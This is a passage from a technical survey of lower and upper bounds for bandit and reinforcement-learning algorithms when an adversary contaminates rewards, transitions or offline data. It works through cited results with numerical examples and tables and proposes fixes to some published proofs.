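Let b be the modulus, and let P and Q be two distributions with means b and 0 that contamination can make identical. On instance A, arm 1 has distribution P and arm 2 has distribution Q; on instance B, they are swapped. Contaminating both arms gives every pull the same observed distribution on both instances. By the two-instance lemma, the regrets on the two instances sum to at least bT, so at least one of them is at least bT/2.

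With unit Gaussians and ε = 0.05, b is about 0.13 and the regret is about 0.066T, or 660 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that picks an arm by tossing a coin has regret of exactly bT/2 on both instances, so for this pair the bound can't be improved.

Contaminating only one arm halves the bound. Suppose arm 2 has a known mean of 0 and arm 1 has a mean of b/2 or −b/2. Contamination can still hide the difference of b between arm 1's two possible means, but each wrong pull now adds only b/2 to the regret, which is therefore at least bT/4.

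Results in robust statistics usually assume a fixed number of independent observations, whereas a bandit learner chooses what to sample next based on what it has seen. The argument about bias still holds because the contamination is independent of the past, so after any history the next reward is a fresh draw from the shared observed law, as the two-instance lemma requires. The error from limited data does depend on the sampling rule, because the number of pulls is random, and bounding it requires the change-of-measure arguments used earlier.

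More exploration does not remove the bias. At ε = 0.05, the standard error of an average of unit Gaussian rewards falls below the bias of 0.066 after about 230 pulls. After a million pulls, the learner can estimate the observed reward distribution almost exactly, but that distribution is consistent with both instances. A learner with a fixed dataset of contaminated rewards would face the same bias.

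Exploration still limits the regret. For Gaussian arms, each median is eventually within b/2 of the true mean, so the arm with the highest median has a gap of at most b. The unavoidable regret therefore lies between bT/2 and bT, apart from the regret incurred during exploration. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves a similar upper bound for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some features before choosing among K actions. For contamination rates up to 1/4, the linear term in its guarantee is at most of order √K × εσ√(log(1/ε)) × T. The logarithmic factor is what we would expect from the modulus, because the rewards have sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails can place a fraction ε of the probability mass about σ√(log(1/ε)) from the mean.

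All these figures measure regret on clean means. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* rejects cumulative regret as a goal because contaminated rewards can be arbitrarily large. Basu and colleagues avoid this problem by contaminating the rewards the learner sees but computing regret from the clean ones.

### Gaps too large to hide

When the gap exceeds the modulus, contamination can still slow the learner down, though it can't make the instances identical. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a learner must pull a worse arm. The bound covers learners that, under any contamination, pull worse arms fewer than T^α times for every α > 0 once T is large. The proof has four steps.

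1. Take an instance on which arm 1 is best and arm a is worse. On a second instance, replace arm a's clean law with one whose mean is above arm 1's, so that arm a is best.
2. Contaminate arm a on both instances and treat the other arms identically. By the divergence decomposition, the divergence between the two histories is the expected number of pulls of arm a times the divergence between its two observed laws.
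3. Consider the event that arm 1 gets at most T − √T pulls. A good learner makes this event rare on the first instance, while on the second it fails to occur with probability only about 1/T. Such different probabilities require a divergence of about log T between the histories.
4. The number of pulls is therefore at least about log T divided by the divergence per pull. Choose the contamination and the new law that make this divergence as small as possible.

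Without contamination, this is the classical bound of Lai and Robbins, which Burnetas and Katehakis extended to general classes of distributions. Contamination makes the divisor smaller.

The contamination that minimises the divergence caps the likelihood ratio between the two observed laws. Suppose the arms are unit-variance Gaussians with means 0 and 1. A clean reward of 3 is about 12 times as likely under the higher mean. With 5% contamination, no reward is more than about 2.6 times as likely under one observed law as under the other, because the contamination adds probability in the tails, where clean rewards would be most informative. Huber used the same capped ratios in 1965 to construct optimal tests for contaminated data.

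The table applies Agrawal and colleagues' formula for Gaussians to ε = 0.05 and several gaps.

| Gap | Divergence, clean | Divergence, contaminated | Pulls needed, clean | Pulls needed, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.256 | 2 log T | 3.9 log T |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 8 log T | 22 log T |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0014 | 50 log T | about 700 log T |
| 0.13 | 0.0085 | 0 | 118 log T | no logarithmic rate |

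The slowdown is modest for a gap of 1 but severe just above the modulus of 0.132. Below the modulus, the divergence is zero, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that logarithmic regret is impossible. The two-instance lemma gives the stronger conclusion that regret is linear in T on the instance or its mirror image.

Once the gap is very large, increasing it further no longer reduces the number of pulls required. Contamination can replace a fraction ε of arm a's rewards with rewards typical of a better arm, and the same fraction of the better arm's rewards with rewards typical of arm a. Basu and colleagues show that the divergence therefore never exceeds (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.05 this limit is 2.65, so the learner must pull arm a at least 0.38 log T times, however bad it is.

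The theorem's premise needs a correction, because no algorithm satisfies it as written. It requires the learner to pull worse arms rarely on every instance in the class. But the class of all unit Gaussians includes pairs of instances with gaps below the modulus, and any algorithm makes at least T/2 wrong pulls on one instance of such a pair. It is enough to require good performance only on instances where every gap exceeds the modulus. The second instance in the proof must then meet this condition too. It can do so if we lower arm 1's mean by the full modulus, which contamination hides completely, and raise arm a's mean to slightly above arm 1's old mean. The divergence per pull is then the same as before, whereas raising arm a's mean alone would require a much larger increase and weaken the bound.

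The paper's algorithm, also called CRIMED, estimates each mean by the median. For Gaussians with gaps above the modulus and any known ε below 1/2, its number of pulls matches the lower bound as T grows. In simulations with three arms, 1% contamination and outliers centred at 10 or −20, its regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of a version using ordinary averages grew linearly. These simulations don't test the hardest case, because the smallest gap, 0.1, was well above the modulus of about 0.013, and outliers so far away barely affect a median.

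CRIMED needs an upper bound on ε that is below 1/2. Without one, contamination could hide a gap of any size, and Agrawal and colleagues show that logarithmic regret is then impossible. The learner can compute the median without ε, but needs ε to know how far the median might be from the true mean.

Basu and colleagues' earlier lower bound uses arms with two possible rewards. It replaces the gap Δ with a corrupted gap of Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ. At ε = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5σ, the bound is about 26 log T pulls, close to the 22 log T for Gaussians. The divergence can be zero when Δ is at most 2σε/√(1 − 2ε). For their mirror-image arms, this is equivalent to a distance of at most ε/(1 − ε).

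However, the bound is too low for their setting, which allows any clean law with finite variance. They treat contamination and heavy tails separately, using contaminated two-point laws for the first and clean Student distributions for the second, whereas fake jackpots combine the two. At ε = 0.01, contamination can hide a gap of 0.2σ when only the variance is known, ten times as much as with the two-point laws.

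### Adversaries that see the data

Random contamination is a suitable model for accidental errors. Basu and colleagues give the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites and sometimes miscounts. These errors don't depend on which treatments the beekeeper chose earlier. An adversary that sees the clean rewards can do more damage with the same number of changes.

In the coin example, contamination has to replace one reward in eleven with a 0 to lower the mean from 0.55 to 0.5. Since 45% of the replaced rewards were already 0, only 5% of all rewards actually change. An adversary that sees the rewards can change just that 5%. If it may alter a fraction ε of rewards, it can use a coupling to produce any law within total variation distance ε of the clean one. It can therefore turn either of two clean laws into their average whenever the distance between them is at most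 2ε, which is nearly twice the limit for random contamination.

A test from Chen, Gao and Ren's *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) shows that 2ε is also the largest distance such an adversary can hide. The test takes the event whose probabilities under the two clean laws differ most, counts how often it occurs, and picks the law under which its probability is closer to the observed frequency. If the distance τ between the laws exceeds 2ε, the two error probabilities sum to at most 4 × exp(−n(τ − 2ε)²/2) for n observations. The theorem is about random contamination, but altering a fraction ε of the observations changes the frequency by at most ε, so the same argument covers an adversary that sees them. With ε = 0.05, this adversary can therefore hide a distance of 0.08, which is too large for random contamination to hide.

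Lower bounds based on random contamination also apply to adversaries that see the data and have enough budget, because such adversaries can ignore what they see. Upper bounds don't carry over in the same way. CRIMED's guarantee allows the contaminating distribution to change from round to round, but its bound for the median assumes independent observations.

A strong adversary, which sees the pulled arm, can also divide its corruption unevenly among the arms. Random contamination affects the same fraction of pulls on every arm, so a rarely pulled arm gets few corrupted rewards. Suppose there are ten arms with rewards in [0, 1], a million rounds and ε = 0.01. Contamination can hide one good arm with a gap of 0.0101, which gives an average regret of about 9,100. A strong adversary that alters the same number of rewards, 10,000, can use them all on the good arm and hide a gap of 1. The hidden-arm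 construction then gives an average regret of about 45,000. The ε-contamination model therefore does not capture the factor K in the lower bound for strong adversaries.

### From a rate to a budget

The number of contaminated rounds is random, with an average of εT. For ε = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so a budget of C = 570 altered rounds is enough in all but about one run in a thousand. The stopping argument for hard caps applies to the remaining runs, and stopping barely changes the regret. A weak adversary can contaminate both arms in the same round, which counts only once toward C.

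Substituting ε = C/T turns regret linear in T into a bound in terms of C. The table shows bT/2 for a budget of 100 altered rounds, without the small correction for the cap.

| Class of rewards | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 51 | 50 |
| Gaussian | 127σ | 125σ |
| Variance at most σ² | 1,010σ | 10,000σ |

In the first two rows, the regret is proportional to C and hardly depends on T. For rewards in [0, 1] it is C/2, the familiar bound with half the constant of the swap. In the last row it is about σ√(CT), which grows with T even when C is fixed, because over a longer horizon the adversary can use each altered round to fake or hide a rarer and larger reward, of order σ√(T/C). If the budget counts the total size of the changes rather than the number of altered rounds, C changes of this size use about σ√(CT) of it, and the regret is again proportional to the budget.

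An adversary with a total budget can concentrate its changes in some of the rounds. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) makes this point to distinguish its ε-contaminated bandit model from work that limits cumulative corruption. Suppose the gap between two Bernoulli arms is 0.1 and the adversary may alter 500 of 10,000 rounds. If it spreads its changes evenly, it contaminates 5% of rounds, which can hide a gap of at most 0.053, so the learner can still achieve logarithmic regret. If it instead contaminates one round in eleven until its budget runs out, it hides the gap completely for about 5,500 rounds and forces a regret of about 275.

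Hiding a general gap Δ requires a contamination rate of Δ/(1 + Δ). The budget then lasts C(1 + Δ)/Δ rounds, and the regret is at least C(1 + Δ)/2. With Δ = 1, this gives a rate of 1/2, a duration of 2C rounds and a regret of C, as in the swap. The gap threshold below which contamination causes linear regret therefore disappears under a total budget, because the adversary can always raise the rate until the gap is hidden. An algorithm designed for 5% contamination has no guarantee against an adversary that raises the rate this way or corrupts all of the first 500 rounds.

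Contamination of 5% can hide a gap of 0.053 throughout a game of a million rounds and force a regret of about 26,000. By contrast, an adversary with a total budget of 500 altered rounds eventually runs out, and a two-armed learner that knows the budget can keep its regret to a multiple of 500 plus the usual regret from noise.

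## Indistinguishable Markov decision processes

An action in a bandit affects only the reward of its own round, whereas an action in an episodic MDP also affects the next state and, through it, later rewards in the episode. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies corrupted transitions as the difficulty that episodic learning adds to the bandit problem. An adversary can make two MDPs look alike by corrupting transitions as well as rewards.

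### Trajectories with the same distribution

The learner's data from one episode is a trajectory, the list of its states, actions and rewards. The probability of a trajectory is a product over the steps h:

Πₕ π(aₕ | earlier steps) × P(rₕ, sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ).

If the observed law P of the reward and next state is the same on instances A and B for every state and action the learner can reach, then every policy π produces the same distribution of trajectories on both. The two-instance lemma then holds with episodes in place of rounds and policies in place of actions. If the observed laws differ slightly, the divergence decomposition adds up the KL divergences between them at the state-action pairs the learner visits, so a difference in a state the learner never enters adds nothing.

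Suppose an episode starts with a choice between two actions. One leads to a state that gives reward 1 in each of the next H = 20 steps, and the other to a state that gives reward 0 in each. In instance A, action 1 leads to the rewarding state, and in instance B, action 2 does. In each of 100 episodes, the adversary swaps the two destinations with probability 1/2. Whichever action the learner takes, it reaches the rewarding state half the time in both instances, and earlier episodes don't help it predict when.

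Regret still compares values in the uncorrupted process, so the wrong action adds 20 to the regret even in an episode where the swap sends the learner to the rewarding state. The regrets on A and B sum to 100 × 20 = 2,000, so one of them is at least 1,000. The adversary forces this regret by altering about 50 transitions, whereas altering 50 rounds in the bandit version of the swap forces a regret of only 50.

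To disguise one Markov decision process as another, the adversary must match the distribution of whole trajectories, not only that of each step. For example, suppose a state always gives a reward of 1, and the adversary wants it to look like an uncorrupted state that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability at each of an episode's 20 steps. If the adversary tosses one coin per episode and erases either all 20 rewards or none, each step gives 1 half the time, but the episode's total is always 0 or 20. The uncorrupted state produces such a total only about once in 500,000 episodes, so the adversary must toss a new coin at every step. Both methods erase 10 rewards per episode on average, but tossing at every step corrupts almost every episode, while tossing once per episode corrupts only half of them.

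### Hiding the difference through rewards

Now suppose the adversary can't alter transitions. Action 1 always leads to state X and action 2 to state Y. State X gives rewards on instance A, and state Y gives them on instance B. The adversary can swap the rewards of X and Y for a whole episode with probability 1/2. The regret on one instance is again at least 1,000, but each swapped episode now requires changing 20 rewards, or about 1,000 over the 100 episodes.

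No other change to the rewards hides this difference with less corruption. The value of action 1 exceeds that of action 2 by 20 on A and falls short of it by 20 on B. As in the bandit swap, one unit of corruption shifts the difference by at most 2, so the two adversaries together need at least 20 units per episode. With a budget of 50 units each, they can keep A and B indistinguishable for five episodes and force a regret of 50, compared with a regret of 1,000 from 50 altered transitions.

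A general inequality explains the difference. At step h of an episode, let ρₕ be the change in the mean reward of the state and action the policy reaches, and τₕ the total variation distance between the clean and altered distributions of the next state. Let mₕ be the number of steps left after step h. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, corruption changes the value of a policy by at most

Σₕ E[ρₕ + τₕ × mₕ].

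Changing a reward shifts the value by at most 1, while changing a transition can shift it by as much as the maximum total reward over the remaining steps. The adversary in the example changes the first transition, when there are still 20 steps that can give a reward. Changing the last transition of an episode would not affect the value.

Altered transitions can also hide a difference only in rewards. Suppose action 1 leads to a vault that gives a reward of 1 per step on A and 0 on B, while action 2 leads to a state that gives 1/2 per step on both. Whenever the learner takes action 1, the adversary sends it to an empty room instead, so the learner gets no evidence about the vault's rewards. Each wrong choice adds 10 to the regret, and 50 altered transitions cover at least 50 episodes, so the regret is at least 250 on one instance. If the adversary instead let the learner into the vault and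 showed a reward of 1/2 at every step, each visit would use 10 units of corruption, and a budget of 50 might last only five episodes.

### Where the factor H comes from

Whether H appears in a lower bound depends on the unit of the budget. The table gives the size of the example's two swaps in three units. For both swaps, H = 20 and the regret on the worse instance is at least 1,000.

| Unit of the budget C | C when transitions are swapped | C when rewards are swapped |
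|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 50 | 50 |
| Altered transitions and rewards on the learner's path | 50 | 1,000 |
| Largest change in an episode, times H | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The regret is therefore CH in the first row and C in the last row for both swaps. The two kinds of corruption differ only in the middle row, where the regret is CH for transitions and C for rewards.

Lykouris and colleagues use the first unit in their work on episodic learning. To argue that a loss of order CH is unavoidable, they take H separate bandits, one per step, with transitions that don't depend on the actions. The adversary sees the learner's policy before each episode. At each step of the first C episodes, it sets the reward to 0 for every action except the one the learner is least likely to take. If that action has reward 1, the learner loses at least 1 − 1/K per step with K actions. With two actions, the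 total loss is at least CH/2.

This argument requires only one instance, because Lykouris and colleagues define regret on each episode's MDP, corrupted or not. Against that benchmark, the learner in the swap example loses 10 per episode on average whatever it does, since it can't predict the swaps. The same H bandits also give a lower bound of CH for regret in the uncorrupted process, but that argument requires a pair of instances. Arm 1 is best at every step in instance A, arm 2 is best at every step in instance B, and the adversary swaps the arms' rewards in half of the first 2C episodes. The factor H in a bound that counts corrupted episodes therefore isn't evidence that actions have later effects.

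Wei and colleagues use the unit in the last row. For corrupted transitions, the largest change over value functions between 0 and 1 equals the total variation distance. Multiplying it by H accounts in advance for the rewards that a diverted learner could miss, which is why H disappears. However, the unit overstates the corruption when an adversary changes a single reward in an episode, because that change is also multiplied by H.

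### A bound built from altered transitions

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, prove a lower bound with a new construction in which the adversary alters only transitions. Their budget measures relative changes in probability. If the clean and altered probabilities of reaching the next state x are P(x) and P̃(x), the cost of a step is

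maxₓ |P̃(x)/P(x) − 1|.

Only corruption at the state and action the learner actually reaches counts toward the budget, so this is a strong adversary. The total corruption over all episodes must be at most C for each step h separately. The adversary can't send the learner to a state that originally had probability zero, which rules out the deterministic swap and the empty room.

The amount of corruption is at least twice the total variation distance and can be far larger when a destination state is rare. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 1 unit of corruption, as does raising it from 0.25 to 0.5.

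Their MDP has four states and d actions, and works as follows.

1. The learner waits in a starting state. At each step it moves to a decision state with probability 1/H, whatever it does.
2. In the decision state, one action leads to a goal with probability 3/4, and every other action does so with probability 1/4. Otherwise the learner reaches a dead end. The right action is drawn at random for each step h, so knowing it for one step says nothing about another.
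3. The learner stays in the goal or the dead end until the episode is over. The goal pays 1 at the last step, and nothing else pays.
4. When the learner takes the right action in the decision state, the adversary lowers its chance of reaching the goal from 3/4 to 1/4.

The change triples the probability of the dead end, so it costs 2, and a budget of C covers C/2 such changes at each step. Until then, all d actions look the same. For each step, this is the hidden-arm construction with d arms, except that the adversary hides the good arm by altering where it leads. A wrong action loses 1/2. Ye and colleagues sum over the H − 2 steps from the second to the second-to-last and obtain

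regret ≥ (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64,

even when the learner knows C. The learner reaches the decision state at most once per episode, so each episode provides evidence about only one step, and the number of episodes must be at least of order dCH + H². With H = 22, d = 11 and C = 100, the bound is 312.5 over about 91,000 episodes.

The proof needs repair because it assumes that in the first dC/2 visits to the decision state at a given step, at least half of the actions get fewer than C/2 tries on average. This fails for a learner that spreads its tries evenly, since every action then gets exactly C/2. Comparing the actions in pairs, as in the example with ten arms, avoids this assumption and gives an average regret of at least (d − 1)C/8 per step, twice the bound stated in the proof.

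The factor H in this bound comes from the adversary's budget, not from the effect of an action on later rewards. Ye and colleagues scale rewards to total at most 1 per episode, and the adversary has a separate budget of C for each step. In the numerical example, it can use up to 2,000 units over the 20 steps, and the bound of 312.5 is (d − 1)/64, or about 0.16, times that total. With a single budget for all steps, the bound would be of order d times the budget, with no factor of H. If the goal instead gave a reward of 1 at every remaining step, a wrong action at step h would lose about (H − h)/2 in reward, and the bound would be of order H²dC, with one factor of H from the separate budgets and the other from the effect on later rewards.

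The algorithm CR-OMLE achieves the matching upper bound. It fits a model of the transitions by maximum likelihood, then follows the best policy for the most favourable plausible model. It gives less weight to observations of state-action pairs for which the plausible models still give different predictions, since corruption can do the most damage there. Its corruption term is CH times the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which none can be predicted from the earlier ones. In a linear MDP, where transition probabilities and mean rewards are linear in d known features, this dimension is of order d, so the corruption term matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

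### Bounds that embed a bandit

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove their lower bounds using bandits, where actions have no later effects. For any learner and any C, some bandit with A arms forces regret of order CA once there are at least 2CA episodes. The proof uses the hidden-arm argument that if a learner tries some arm fewer than C times, the adversary can hide that arm's reward throughout.

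*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, the published version of this work, has an upper bound with a corruption term of order CSA, where C is the number of corrupted episodes, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A tree-shaped MDP explains the factor S, which a bandit with only A arms doesn't, because its states and transitions give the learner more options than any one state offers. The first few actions of an episode choose a path through a tree with S states, and one action at one leaf gives a reward of 1. At least half of the states are leaves, so at least SA/2 leaf-action pairs could carry the reward. An adversary that sees the learner's actions corrupts an episode only when the learner chooses the rewarding pair, which forces a regret of order CSA.

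Wu and colleagues also consider learners that don't know C. If a learner guarantees regret of order √K + K^α × C^β over K episodes for every C, with high probability, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. This follows from the earlier result that a strong adversary with a budget C of order √K can make such a learner's regret linear in K. At that budget, K^α × K^(β/2) must therefore be at least of order K. Terms of order C√K and C² both satisfy this condition with equality.

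Wei and colleagues achieve a bound of √K + C without knowing C. This bound has α = 0 and β = 1, which violates the condition. The two results are compatible because Wei and colleagues assume a weak adversary.

### When the adversary can scramble every episode

The difference between corrupting rewards and corrupting transitions becomes much larger when corruption is unlimited. Lykouris and colleagues report that an algorithm by Jin and co-authors keeps regret near the best possible rate when an adversary chooses all the rewards but the transitions stay fixed. This is the counterpart of Exp3's guarantee for bandits. No such guarantee exists for adversarial transitions when the learner sees only its own trajectory. Ye and colleagues cite Tian and co-authors for this difficulty.

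An example with two actions and 20 steps shows the cause. The learner receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if it has followed a secret sequence of 20 actions, and 0 otherwise. The state shows whether all its actions so far match the sequence. In the uncorrupted process, each failed episode reveals the first wrong action, so the learner finds the whole sequence within 21 episodes.

Now suppose the adversary tosses a coin after every step except the last to decide whether to swap the "on track" and "off track" states. The states the learner sees then carry no information about its progress, so it has to guess the whole sequence at once from 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities. In 10,000 episodes, its chance of finding the right one is below 1%. A fixed policy that follows the secret sequence and ignores the states would earn 1 in every episode, even on the corrupted process, so the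 regret is almost 10,000.

This exponential difficulty doesn't carry over to bounds in terms of a corruption budget. The adversary has to corrupt every episode to hide the learner's progress, because a few uncorrupted episodes would reveal the sequence. It therefore corrupts one episode for each unit of regret.

### Offline data

In offline learning, the learner can't explore and has to output a policy from a fixed set of records, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Its loss is the difference in value, in the uncorrupted process, between the best policy and the one the learner outputs. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary inspect all the records and replace a fraction ε of them with arbitrary records.

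Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records with rewards between 0 and 1, spread evenly over d = 20 actions in a single state, and an adversary may alter a fraction ε = 0.01 of them. If the adversary spreads its 100 changes evenly, it can shift each action's average reward by at most 0.01. If it makes all 100 changes to one action's 500 records, it can shift that action's average by up to 100/500 = 0.2, or dε. An action whose true mean is 0.3 in one instance and 0.7 in another can then appear to have a mean of about 0.5 in both. If a second action has a true mean of 0.5 in both instances, the learner can't tell whether the first action is better or worse than the second, and its expected loss is at least 0.1 in one of the instances.

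More data doesn't reduce the shift, because with a million records the adversary can alter 10,000 of them. This is the contamination bias of robust statistics, but the adversary has raised the contamination rate from 1% to 20% by concentrating its changes. In ordinary robust estimation of a mean with d coordinates, the error need not grow with d. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner here facing a separate estimation problem for each state-action pair. The adversary can choose which of these problems to corrupt.

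Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dHε for linear MDPs of dimension d, though their abstract gives the weaker form, dε. An MDP with S states and A actions is a linear MDP with d = SA. They arrange the states in a tree. Half the actions at each inner state lead to its children, and the others lead back to the same state. At a leaf, every action leads back to that leaf.

For example, take a tree with 7 states, of which 4 are leaves, and 4 actions per state, so that d = 28. The dataset has 1,000 records of each state-action pair, and ε is 1%, so the adversary can alter 280 of the 28,000 records. On both instances, a leaf action a\* gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.14. Another leaf action a′ always gives 0 on the first instance, but gives 1 with probability 0.28 on the second. On the second instance, the adversary erases the roughly 280 rewards recorded for a′, which gives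 the two datasets the same distribution. The probability that 280 changes are enough to erase them all is slightly more than one half.

With H = 20, the learner reaches a leaf after two moves and can repeat its chosen action for the other 18 steps. If it chooses wrongly, it loses 0.14 × 18 = 2.52 per episode. When the adversary succeeds in making the instances indistinguishable, which it can do without changing any transitions, the learner's expected loss is at least 1.26 on one of them. The factor H appears because the adversary's budget counts individual records, while the learner's policy uses the corrupted estimate at almost every step of an episode.

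The proof lets a′ be the least-recorded of all the state-action pairs, which could be one that moves the learner down the tree. The learner could then collect its reward only once per episode, and the bound would lose the factor H. Restricting a′ to pairs that lead back to the same state fixes this. All but S − 1 of the SA pairs do so, so the constant hardly changes.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses a similar tree for a budget that measures the size of the changes. It scales rewards by 1/H, which cancels the gain from repeating an action.

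### Is the dimension factor specific to offline data?

Zhang and colleagues contrast their bound with the best one then known for online learning, which is of order Hε and has no factor d. That bound is from *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, 2021), where the adversary can alter every reward and transition in a fraction ε of the episodes. The paying-state example gives the same rate. Suppose the better action reaches the paying state with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.45. An adversary that alters 5% of the episodes can make both probabilities 1/2. The two actions differ in value by 0.1 × 20 = 2, so on one of the instances the learner's final policy loses at least 1 on average, which is Hε.

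The factor d also arises online, by the least-pulled-arm argument, if the adversary sees the learner's actions. With 20 arms, some arm gets at most 5% of the pulls on average. If that arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and the others always give 0, erasing its rewards changes at most 0.5% of the rounds on average. A budget of 1% is then enough to erase them all with probability at least 1/2, in which case the learner finishes with no evidence of which arm is good. The hidden arm's mean reward of 0.1 is dε/2, with d = 20 and ε = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows the learner to choose in advance how often to record each action. Recording all actions equally often is the best choice for the worst case, but it still leaves each action with only 1/d of the data.

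### The role of coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the states and actions that matter. If an action makes up a share p of the records, an adversary that alters a fraction ε of all records can shift the action's average reward by up to ε/p. The table shows this shift for 10,000 records, of which 100 are altered.

| Share of the records | Records of the action | Largest shift in its average |
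|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |

For linear MDPs, Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, where φ is the feature vector of a record. When each state-action pair has its own coordinate, ξ is the share of records that come from the least-recorded pair. If feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 1/d. Their algorithm applies robust regression backwards from the last step, and with unlimited data its loss is at most of order H³ε/ξ. With the best possible coverage, ξ = 1/d, this bound becomes H³dε, which is H² times the lower bound. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε or ξ if its regression method doesn't.

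Real datasets rarely cover every action, so a learner may aim to do as well as any policy whose own actions the data cover. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage by the relative condition number κ. When each state-action pair is treated separately, κ is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For example, if a policy always takes the same action and that action makes up half of the records, κ = 2.

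A rarely recorded action can look better than it is. Suppose action 1 has half of the records and a mean of 0.6, while action 2 has 100 records, all of which the adversary has changed from 0 to 1. A learner that compares averages picks action 2 and loses 0.6. If the learner knows that ε is 1%, it can subtract the largest possible shift from each average. Action 2 then scores 1 − 1 = 0, action 1 scores at least 0.56, and the learner picks action 1. Apart from sampling noise, this rule loses at most 2ε/p compared with any action that has a share p of the records.

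For linear MDPs, Zhang and colleagues use a different penalty, which for separate pairs is of order H√(ε/p). With H = 1, ε = 1% and p = 5%, √(ε/p) is 0.45, compared with 0.2 for ε/p. They accept the larger penalty because ε/p grows too fast when coverage is very poor. The loss in their guarantee therefore grows with √(κε), while their lower bound is linear in ε. In their simulations, neither penalty was tight at every level of coverage.

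This approach requires a known ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some knowledge of ε is necessary. Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 records, of which 100 are of arm 1 and all show a reward of 1. The records of arm 2 average 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better by 0.5. But arm 1 could always give a reward of 0, and an adversary could have changed all 100 of its records, in which case arm 2 is better by 0.5. A learner whose loss vanishes on clean data as the dataset grows must choose arm 1, so it loses 0.5 in the corrupted case. It does so even though arm 2 has 99% of the records, which means the data cover the better policy almost perfectly.

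This is consistent with the guarantee for unknown ε under full coverage, which allows a loss of order 1 here because ξ is 0.01, the same as ε. The impossibility result applies to guarantees that depend only on how well the data cover the policy the learner competes with.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that offline learning is strictly harder, since an online learner could try arm 1 in half of the rounds and reduce the possible shift to 0.02. This works if the learner only has to name a good arm at the end. If it also needs low regret on clean data, it can't keep trying an arm that looks bad, and a strong adversary with an unknown budget can exploit that online too.

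Ye and colleagues find the same dependence on coverage when the adversary alters transitions. Their lower bound on the loss is of order C/(T × Cov), where T is the number of recorded trajectories and the coefficient Cov plays the role of ξ. For separate state-action pairs, Cov is the smallest share of trajectories in which a pair appears at a given step. They reuse the four-state MDP, but the policy that collected the data usually took one particular wrong action and divided the small remaining probability among the others, including the right one.

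Suppose the right action at some step appears in 500 of a million trajectories and leads to the goal with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the other actions. Making its outcomes match theirs raises its probability of leading to the dead end from 0.4 to 0.6, which uses 0.5 of the corruption budget per record. A budget of 250, or 0.00025 per trajectory, is therefore enough to hide the right action completely.

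Ye and colleagues' upper bound for offline data is larger than this lower bound by a factor of H. In the hard instance, Cov falls as 1/H, because the learner's one visit to the decision state can come at any of the H steps. They suggest that this may explain the gap, but leave the question open.
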